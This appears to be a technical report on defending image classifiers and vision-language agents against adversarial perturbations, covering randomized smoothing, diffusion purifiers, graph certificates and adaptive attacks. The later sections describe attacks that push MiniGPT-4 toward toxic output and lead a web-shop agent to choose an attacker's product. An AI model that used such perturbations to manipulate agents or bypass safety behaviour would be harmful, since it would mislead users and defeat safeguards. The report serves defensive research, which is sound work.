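Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA at least 0.99 and pB at most 0.01:

R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value by 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

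The bound holds for every attack because the attacker can only move the centre of the noise. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ without changing its shape, and the two clouds overlap. If f labels 99% of the first cloud "cat", it has to label part of the second cloud "cat" as well. Cohen and colleagues calculated the smallest this part can be when there are two classes. The worst possible f puts its 1% of errors where the shift helps the attacker most, at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ. This f is a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The shift moves the cloud ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the probability of "cat" is still at least:

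Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes for "cat". At length 1.16, this minimum falls to 50%, and another label could win.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the cat example from the start of the report, that distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072), or 0.90. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 96.4% of noisy copies "cat", and R is also 0.90. The attack that fooled the classifier had a length of 1.74, so it fell outside this radius.

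Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from votes. They took 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to count how often it appears. They used the count to calculate a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and set pB to one minus that bound. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits R to about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g labels correctly with an R at least that large.

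### Putting a denoiser in front

A large radius requires f to be accurate under heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers never see in training. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and put a denoiser D in front of it:

f(x + ε) = classifier( D(x + ε) )

The theorem holds for any function f, deterministic or random, so f can include the denoiser. On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. A denoiser trained with access to the classifier raised this to 33%, and one trained on substitute classifiers raised it to 31%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services whose internal workings they couldn't see.

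The purifier's task is easier here than in earlier defences because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a chosen strength. The guarantee holds even if the attacker's perturbation remains after denoising.

The theorem also covers DiffPure with a majority vote, since DiffPure adds Gaussian noise and then applies a random function. Its usual noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17, so even an image with pA = 0.99 has a certified radius of only about 0.40. The attacks at 8/255 that defeated DiffPure could have an L2 norm more than four times that radius.

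### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. A diffusion model already handles all of them, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one without any further training. They only had to find the time step with the right amount of noise:

σ² = (1 − α)/α

Here σ is on the diffusion model's brightness scale from −1 to 1, so the usual σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and α is 0.8. The method multiplies the noisy image by √α, runs the diffusion model once, and classifies the model's estimate of the clean image.

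Running the full reverse process made the classifier less accurate. One-step estimates are blurry but mostly faithful, while the full process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise added at every random step, which destroys information about the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also points to errors that accumulate over the steps. A test with a deterministic 18-step sampler supports the first explanation. At σ = 0.5, it raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, so using many steps isn't harmful in itself.

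Training on many noise levels also improved accuracy. At σ = 0.5, a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels gave 72.3% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for one trained only at σ = 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues kept the random steps and averaged out their effect by voting. Their method, DensePure, denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using ten random steps each time, and takes the most common label as that copy's vote. The certificate comes from the votes of many noisy copies, as before. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy when this inner vote was used but lowered it otherwise.

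The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several Euclidean radii.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33 | 14 | – | – | 56 | 41 | 19 |
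| One diffusion step (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) | 77.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 37.4 |

The rows differ in more than the denoiser. The two diffusion methods used larger classifiers trained on extra images, and for CIFAR-10 Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images. Extra data isn't essential, since a fine-tuned classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. When Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method on ImageNet, it scored 59.8% at a radius of 1.0 instead of 54.3%, so DensePure's advantage there is closer to 7 points than to 13.

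### One noise level for all radii

These figures also overstate how well every method would do in deployment, because each figure comes from the noise level that works best at that radius, and a deployed system has to choose one level. For the one-step method on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gives a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 gives 29.5% at a radius of 2.0, but only 50.0% at 0.5, and reduces accuracy on clean images from 82.8% to 60.0%.

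Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed network picks σ, and this choice has its own certified radius, so the final guarantee holds only up to the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 gave 64.4%, 52.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 gave 47.8%, 37.4% and 24.0%. The adaptive system therefore certifies images at all three radii, but fewer at each than the better of the two fixed levels. Its figures are also well below DensePure's.

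### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Certified radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. A perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and one of 4/255 on a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph can have a length of 6.1. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against changes to every value only up to a third of one brightness step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

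Brightening every pixel of a photograph by four steps is hard to see, but the change has a length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. Smooth perturbations like those that defeated DiffPure's majority vote can also be long but hard to see. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing can't guarantee anything about such changes from the votes alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its label.

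Certification is also slow. At the speeds Carlini and colleagues report, processing 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes, and processing 10,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph takes about four hours. DensePure runs its diffusion network 400 times per copy instead of once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. It achieves this by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, an approximation that the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not need.

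A system that only has to predict a label can use far fewer copies, but it must abstain when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common, even within the certified radius, by bringing the votes for the two leading labels almost level. The certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image at the usual setting. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, considers even this too high for security-critical uses.

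### Certificates for graphs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for edges, which either exist or don't. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, instead flip entries of the adjacency matrix at random and take a vote over a GNN's predictions on the resulting graphs. Flipping every entry with the same probability would add far too many edges to most graphs. In Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers, even a 1% probability adds about 28 random edges per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one. Their certificate gives the number of edges that an attacker can add or delete anywhere in the graph without changing a node's predicted label.

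Suppose p₊ = 0, the smoothing deletes each edge with probability 0.9, and the GNN labels a node correctly on 99% of the thinned graphs. If an attacker adds six false edges, the smoothing deletes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The GNN then receives the same kind of graph as it would have without the attack, so the correct label keeps at least 0.9⁶ × 0.99, or 53%, of the votes and remains the majority. With seven false edges, this bound falls below half and the guarantee fails. The drawback of deleting so many edges is that the GNN receives only about a tenth of the real ones.

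In Bojchevski and colleagues' experiments, robustness was hardest to certify against added edges. Certifying it against more added edges requires a higher p₊, but at p₊ = 0.1 the smoothed classifier labels fewer than half of the nodes correctly even without an attack.

A graph purifier can repair much of this damage. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans each randomised graph before the GNN sees it. Its best purifier compares the features of every pair of nodes, removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between similar ones. The defender knows how many edges the smoothing changed on average and uses this to set how many to remove and add. As with images, the purifier counts as part of the base classifier, so the existing certificate applies unchanged. On Citeseer, another citation network, cleaning raised accuracy on the unattacked graph from 14.7% to 70.9%.

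Lai and colleagues also discard votes in which the GNN has low confidence. With both changes, certified accuracy against up to 20 added edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%. However, the proof for the discarding step looks faulty. In the version for images, they use each label's share of the remaining votes in the formula for R. Suppose 9.9% of all noisy copies give a confident "cat", 0.1% give a confident "dog", and the system discards the rest. "Cat" then has 99% of the remaining votes, which gives a radius of 2.33σ. But in the worst case, a perturbation of length 1.5σ reduces the confident "cat" votes to 0.3% of all copies and raises the "dog" votes to 5.6%, so the label changes well inside the supposed radius. The theorem for graphs relies on the same substitution, so 72.6% may be too high.

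This problem doesn't affect the purifier. Lai and colleagues also tested it alone with GNNCert, which uses no random noise. GNNCert divides the edges into fixed groups, and the GNN votes once on each group, so a false edge can change only one vote. On Cora-ML, cleaning each group's graph before the vote improved accuracy on unattacked graphs by 12.7% and certified accuracy by 13.9%.

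## Training the purifier with the classifier in view

DiffPure's diffusion model is trained only on clean images, so it can work with any classifier for such images. Other methods give up some of this independence to gain robustness. Some use a trained classifier to guide the purifier while it cleans an image, some train the purifier on the classifier's errors, and some train the two together.

### Matching features instead of pixels

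In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel. On ImageNet photographs attacked with a budget of 16/255, it removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining error grew through the classifier's layers until, near the output, it was almost as large as the error from an untreated attack.

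A pixel loss gives no special importance to the errors that affect the classifier most. Liao and colleagues therefore compared what the classifier computes from the denoised image x̂ and from the clean image x:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Using the logits, the scores from which the classifier computes its class probabilities, raised accuracy under the same attacks to 69.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. Training on the classification loss, which requires labels, gave 73.2% accuracy under attack and 74.9% on clean images.

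The logit-trained denoiser's output images had more pixel error than the attacked images. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation, but it had also learned to add changes that push the classifier towards the right answer. These changes also worked on a different classifier, which kept 71.7% accuracy with this denoiser and 72.9% with one trained for it. A version of the method won a 2017 competition among 107 teams.

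Liao and colleagues had computed their attacks on classifiers without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations of only 4/255, and the attack could produce any chosen wrong label. The attack needed no special technique because the denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness. The denoiser had been trained on 210,000 attacked images prepared in advance, none of which targeted the combined system.

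### Consulting the classifier during purification

COUP, a diffusion purifier from 2024, uses the classifier without training either network. Its designers were concerned that denoising can carry an image across the boundary between two classes. To prevent this, *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* adds a second term to the score that directs the reverse process:

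s(x, t) + λ · ∇ₓ log max_y p(y | x)

The score s moves the image towards more probable images. The second term moves it towards images that the classifier labels with more confidence, and λ sets how strongly it does so. COUP runs the reverse process directly on the attacked image, without adding noise first. Anyone who changes the classifier only has to connect the new one and perhaps adjust λ.

The purifier has no access to the true label, so its guidance raises the classifier's confidence in whichever label currently has the highest probability. If an attack has moved a cat picture to 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", the guidance pushes it further towards "dog", and the score has to counteract that push.

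Croce and colleagues tested a defence that relied on this kind of push alone. Its designers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But making a classifier more confident in its own predictions doesn't move its decision boundary. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

COUP can do better than that defence because the score may still move an image back across the boundary. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.05%, but this was measured using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, which had also overstated DiffPure's robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.7% under PGD with exact gradients. It also compares COUP and DiffPure with the same classifier on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. COUP has 41.6% robust and 92.1% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 93.9% for DiffPure,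 so the guidance gains about two points under attack and loses about two on clean images.

### Training a separate guide

An attacker who can fool the classifier can also fool the guidance that comes from it. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, therefore trained a second classifier, f, to act only as a guide. Their adversarially guided diffusion model (AGDM) leaves the diffusion model and the protected classifier unchanged. The guide's training loss is:

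CE(f(x), y) + 6 · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on clean images. D measures how far an attack can move the guide's output, so the second term trains the guide to respond little to perturbations. At each reverse step, AGDM shifts the mean μ of the next image:

μ → μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ) − s · Σ · ∇D(f(xₐ), f(xₜ))

The first addition raises the guide's confidence in a label. The second keeps the guide's output for the current image xₜ close to its output for the attacked image xₐ. GDMP makes a similar comparison between pixels, so it can restore the perturbation. Comparing the guide's outputs is less likely to restore a perturbation that hardly affects them.

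Under PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AGDM had 64.1% robust accuracy and DiffPure had 46.8%, with clean accuracy of about 90% for both. On ImageNet at 4/255, AGDM raised robust accuracy from 38.7% to 45.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 71.5% to 68.8%. AGDM also did better than DiffPure against StAdv, an attack that bends the image (59.4% vs. 55.0%). The guide doesn't depend on the protected classifier, so one guide can serve several classifiers that use the same classes.

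Much of the gain may come from adversarial training, because the guide is an adversarially trained classifier. Three such classifiers without a purifier scored between 65.0% and 66.0% under the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was two to three points lower than AGDM's. The experiments don't include the guide's accuracy on its own, which would show how much the diffusion model adds.

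The attack may also have been too weak. It is unclear from the evaluation whether the attack included the second derivatives through the guidance. Omitting them had made GDMP look more robust than it was.

### Fine-tuning the purifier on attacks

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, changed the purifier's own weights. Their best system adds Gaussian noise to an image, blanks out random patches, and has a GAN restore the result. The GAN has already learned to do this on clean images. Fine-tuning then repeats two steps:

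1. Compute attacks on the whole system with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step.
2. Update the purifier's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and leave the classifier's weights unchanged.

The loss for an attacked image x′ is:

L_gen(x′) + 0.1 · CE( y, f(g(t(x′))) )

Here t adds the noise and blanks out patches, g is the purifier, and f is the classifier. L_gen is the GAN's original loss, which favours realistic outputs close to x′. Since x′ is the attacked image, this term rewards the purifier for restoring both the content and the perturbation. The classification term penalises the restored perturbation only to the extent that it misleads the classifier.

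Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 72.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In a separate test with a smaller classifier, it raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%, probably because the purifier learned to fill the blank patches with detail that the classifier recognises. Robust accuracy rose less, from 63.1% to 68.8%, under PGD with averaging and an ℓ2 budget of 1.

Training on attacks could make the purifier specialise in them, and this happened in one experiment. When the system blanked out patches but added no noise, the fine-tuned purifier gave 92.0% accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, but 36.7% under 20 steps of PGD. With noise, the figures were 89.8% and 84.6%, so noise seems to prevent most of the specialisation. However, all four figures probably overstate robustness, because the attacks used BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient,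 even though the purifier is a GAN and therefore differentiable.

The version with noise also held up against other kinds of attack. It scored 56.4% under StAdv, slightly more than DiffPure.

AToP is too slow to use with most diffusion models because every training step runs the purifier. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

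In 2025, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model with a method called the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover the image to which the noise was added, so if that image contains an attack, recovering it accurately also restores the attack. ADBM trains on attacked images with added noise and uses the clean originals as targets, so the reverse process learns to remove both the attack and the noise.

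Dou and colleagues report that ADBM has 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with exact gradients, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same type of classifier. Clean accuracy is 91.9% for ADBM and 92.5% for DiffPure. ADBM was trained on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value, but it also gained about five points against attacks that limit the sum of all changes.

### Rebuilding hidden patches

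AMRM-Pure, by Dou and colleagues, adds classifier training to a purifier that also works without it. The purifier uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The network's attention weights determine how much each visible patch contributes to the reconstruction. To rebuild one hole in a roll of tape, for example, the network relies mainly on a similar hole and the surrounding patches. Dou and colleagues found that even tiny perturbations shift these weights to distant, unrelated patches and make the reconstruction worse.

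AMRM-Pure purifies an image by lowering the reconstruction error L_rec in small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(xₖ)) )

This method adapts PGD for defence by changing the image to reduce a loss, with clipping to keep the total change small. The stronger of its two versions uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns to rebuild hidden patches.

To fine-tune the purifier, Dou and colleagues compute attacks on the purifier and classifier together, then update the purifier's weights to reduce the classification loss on the attacked images while keeping the classifier fixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.1%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.9% and clean accuracy from 75.5% to 79.5%. Fine-tuning used ℓ∞ attacks, but accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 also rose, from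 64.5% to 73.6%.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning a purifier depends on keeping the same classifier. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a purifier with one classifier, then used it with a larger one. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the larger classifier's robust accuracy was 52.1% with the purifier before fine-tuning, 58.4% with the transferred purifier, and 63.9% with one apparently fine-tuned for it. About half of the gain therefore transferred under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with less than a quarter under ℓ2 attacks.

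The gain also depends heavily on the number of time steps. With 20 steps, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 50.4% to 51.3%. With 25 steps the gain was 11.6 points, and with 30 it was 6.5. Dou and colleagues note this sensitivity but don't explain why five more steps make so much difference.

The sign function in the purification step is another reason to doubt these figures. Its derivative is zero wherever it is defined, so backpropagation through the step amounts to BPDA with the identity, which can be too weak against purifiers that take many steps. The method Dou and colleagues used for exact gradients comes from work on diffusion purifiers, whose steps are smooth. Nobody has yet attacked AMRM-Pure with a method that accounts for the sign function, so its true robustness may be well below 62.1%.

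### Sharing one network

Self-supervised online adversarial purification (SOAP) goes furthest in joining the two tasks. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to classify images and, at the same time, to perform a second task that needs no labels:

minimise L_class + α · L_aux

The two tasks share most of the network. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an attack disturbing the shared features should disturb both tasks. SOAP can measure L_aux without knowing the true label, so it purifies an image by changing its pixels to reduce that loss, using the same kind of sign steps as AMRM-Pure.

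They tried several second tasks, including predicting how far an image had been rotated. The one that worked best on CIFAR-10 was consistency, which compares the network's outputs c for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy a(x):

L_aux = ‖c(x) − c(a(x))‖²

With a ResNet-18, SOAP had 51.0% accuracy under FGSM and 51.4% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 42.1% under PGD. SOAP's clean accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended network. FGSM, which takes only one step, lowered SOAP's accuracy slightly more than PGD did, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients.

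Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while keeping L_aux low, so that the purifier would have little to correct. It didn't reduce accuracy further, and they concluded that knowing the defence gave an attacker no advantage. But they computed the attack's gradients at the input, without accounting for the steps the purifier would take from there.

Croce and colleagues' attack followed the image through those steps, averaging the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images to push the whole sequence towards a wrong label. SOAP's accuracy fell to 3.7%, and SOAP took 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone. Dou and colleagues report a similar accuracy, 4.6%, for a larger network under their own attack. They also attacked AMRM-Pure using a combined loss like the one Shi and colleagues had used, and found this attack weaker than their main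 one. Croce and colleagues' attack would be a more useful test of AMRM-Pure, because its steps are so similar to SOAP's.

Consistency has the same weakness as COUP's confidence. If the network confidently labels both the attacked cat image and its flipped copy "dog", L_aux is low and the purifier has almost nothing to correct. SOAP can't protect a classifier that is already in use, because the classifier must also be trained on the second task.

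### Results under the most informative attacks

The table gives the most informative result for each method. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except the feature-matching denoiser's, which are for ImageNet at 4/255. The classifiers and attacks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

None of the evaluations purified each input several times and then either required every resulting label to be correct or took a majority vote. This makes no difference for the feature-matching denoiser and SOAP, which always return the same output for the same input. If every label had to be correct, the other methods could lose much of their robustness, as DiffPure did.

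| Method | What trains with the classifier in view | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUP | Nothing | 90.3% | 41.7% | PGD, exact gradients |
| AGDM | A separate guide | 90.4% | 64.1% | PGD with averaging |
| Feature-matching denoiser | The purifier, on fixed attacks | 76.2% | 0% | PGD, exact gradients |
| ADBM | The purifier, on attacked and clean pairs | 91.9% | 47.7% | PGD, exact gradients |
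| AToP | The purifier, on attacks against the whole system | 90.6% | 72.9% | AutoAttack with averaging |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | The purifier, on attacks against the whole system | 93.1% | 62.1% | PGD, reported as exact |
| SOAP | The classifier and the purification task together | 83.7% | 3.7% | PGD variant with BPDA |

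## Image purifiers in front of vision-language agents, and what they cost

Vision-language models are a harder test of the claim that one purifier can serve many models. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a language model reads the embeddings together with a text prompt and writes an answer. An agent built on such a model can look at a screenshot and act on it, for example by choosing a product in a web shop. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can perturb that picture. Retraining a vision-language model takes far more compute than retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a ready-made purifier would be especially useful.

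### Captions survive better than text

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffCAP, a purifier that chooses how much noise to add to each image. It adds noise in small steps and computes the image's embedding after each one. Once two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means identical directions), it stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Fu and colleagues take a stable embedding as a sign that the noise has neutralised the attack.

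They support this with a theorem based on randomised smoothing, in which more noise gives a larger certified radius. The theorem assumes that the model scores the right label above the others by a fixed margin at every noise level, even when noise has almost erased the image. It also requires far more noise than DiffCAP uses. For a perturbation of 2/255 on a 256-by-256-pixel image, and a model that labels 99% of noisy copies correctly, the formula gives a diffusion time of about 0.48, whereas DiffCAP usually stops before 0.075.

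DiffCAP preserved caption quality well when placed in front of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches those written by people, was 115.5 on clean photographs without a purifier. An attack at 2/255 reduced it to 4.0, and DiffCAP restored it to 119.6. On TextVQA, a set of questions that mostly require reading text in photographs, purification itself caused much of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy on clean images was 37.1% without a purifier, 28.3% with DiffCAP and 20.9% with DiffPure. Slight blurring may make a word unreadable even when it leaves objects recognizable.

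These attacks targeted LLaVA without the purifier. An adaptive attack at 8/255 on 100 images lowered TextVQA accuracy with DiffCAP only from 25.1% to 21.7%, but it used BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that this approximation is fair for blurring and JPEG compression, which return an image close to the input, but works poorly for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

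### Noise that the purifier leaves behind

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, found another obstacle to using one purifier for every model. They perturbed images to make MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, write toxic text more often, and tested it on 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke such text. MiniGPT-4 wrote toxic text on 34.8% of prompts with a clean image, 59.4% with an image attacked at 32/255, and 45.5% after DiffPure had cleaned the attacked image. Adding Gaussian noise to the clean image gave 44.1%. DiffPure, run at a low noise level, had turned the attack into something close to random noise, which also made MiniGPT-4 write toxic text more often.

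DiffPure-VLM keeps the purifier and fine-tunes the model's vision encoder on noisy images, using about 6,500 examples of general and safety-related instructions. The fine-tuning takes about three hours on one GPU. The fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 wrote toxic text on 16.0% of prompts with clean images, 53.7% with attacked images and 13.6% with attacked images that had been purified, so fine-tuning gave little protection without the purifier.

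Some models may not need this step. LLaVA tolerates noise better. A version fine-tuned on an earlier safety dataset wrote toxic text on 50.3% of prompts with clean images, 70.4% with attacked images and 51.1% after purification. A purifier can therefore work for several models only if each tolerates the noise it leaves. The attacks in these experiments were not designed to defeat the purifier.

### Resizing and fine detail

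Diffusion purifiers often resize the input to the diffusion model's training resolution, typically 256 by 256 pixels. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how this resizing affects an agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, the agent answers TextVQA questions about photographs at their original size. In the other, it must pick the product named in the search box from five photographs on a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels.

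Lin and colleagues' main purifier, DC-4, is a shortened version of an existing one, Divide-and-Conquer. It adds more noise to the 15% of the image where the model's vision encoder responds most strongly and less to the rest. It then runs the diffusion network four times, compared with 200 in the original. They keep the full resolution by cutting the input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purifying each tile and blending the results.

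DC-4 lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA questions by 4.0 percentage points with tiles (95% interval 0.5 to 7.6) and by 35.7 points with the whole photograph resized to 256 by 256 (29.5 to 42.0). On shop pages, the losses were 3.0 points with tiles and 16.5 with resizing. Resizing a 960-pixel-wide page shrinks a 12-pixel-wide letter to about 3 pixels, and the diffusion model can't recover strokes that have disappeared.

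The loss of 4.0 points was measured by purifying each photograph 20 times and taking a vote on the answer. With a single purification, the average loss was 10.8 points. The loss also depends on the model behind the purifier. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, it was 58.8 points with resizing and about 26.5 even with the tiled version.

Purifying only the parts of an image that the agent reads doesn't reduce the accuracy loss. On TextVQA, purifying just the tiles with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole photograph, while purifying everything else barely lowered it. Attacks are also more effective on text. With equal effort, an attack at 8/255 confined to the letters succeeded on 50% of photographs, compared with 5% for an attack confined to an equally large area without text.

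### Attackers who don't know the purifier

On the shop pages, the attacker perturbs the photo of one wrong product with a budget of 64/255. Changes of this size are visible, but two people recognised the perturbed products at least as accurately as the clean ones. Lin and colleagues optimised some of the attacks to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process uploaded pictures. Without a defence, these attacks made the agent pick the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

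DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy (76.7% to 92.5%). Lin and colleagues compared it with JPEG compression, rounding and random noise at settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than DC-4 did. The best of these kept 40.0% (28.3% to 51.7%), barely above the undefended agent's maximum of 38%. Much stronger JPEG compression kept 68.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-4 kept 78.3%, while the best transformation under the same limit on clean accuracy loss kept 28.3%.

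The amount of noise mattered more than where DC-4 added it. Against a wider set of attacks, DC-4 kept 87.5% with its mask and 84.2% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. SSNI, a purifier that estimates a noise level for each input, kept 56.7%, while a fixed level that reduced performance on clean inputs by the same amount kept 75.0%. Lin and colleagues found that SSNI's estimate hardly rises for smooth perturbations because the method barely distinguishes them from ordinary picture content. DiffCAP, which also sets its noise level from the input, kept only 30.0%.

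DC-4 protected the agent without restoring the product photographs. After purification, a photograph typically kept about 91% of the energy of a smooth perturbation. This fits Wang, Zheng and colleagues' finding that purifiers rarely return an image to its clean state and more often make the system respond less to the perturbation.

### Attackers who know the purifier

Lin and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on the same pages. It runs 60 steps of PGD through the tiles and every denoising step, using exact gradients averaged over two random runs. They ran it with both a pixel-by-pixel perturbation and a smooth one. For each page, they based robust accuracy on the most effective attack, whether or not it was made with knowledge of the purifier.

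| Defence on shop pages | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware | Robust accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16 brightness steps | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
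| SSNI (20 pages) | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DC-4 lost 30 points, but it still did better against the informed attacker than JPEG compression or random noise did against the uninformed one. Adding more noise outside the mask raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by another 2.3 points. Lee and Kim had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the best noise level was higher for a stronger attack.

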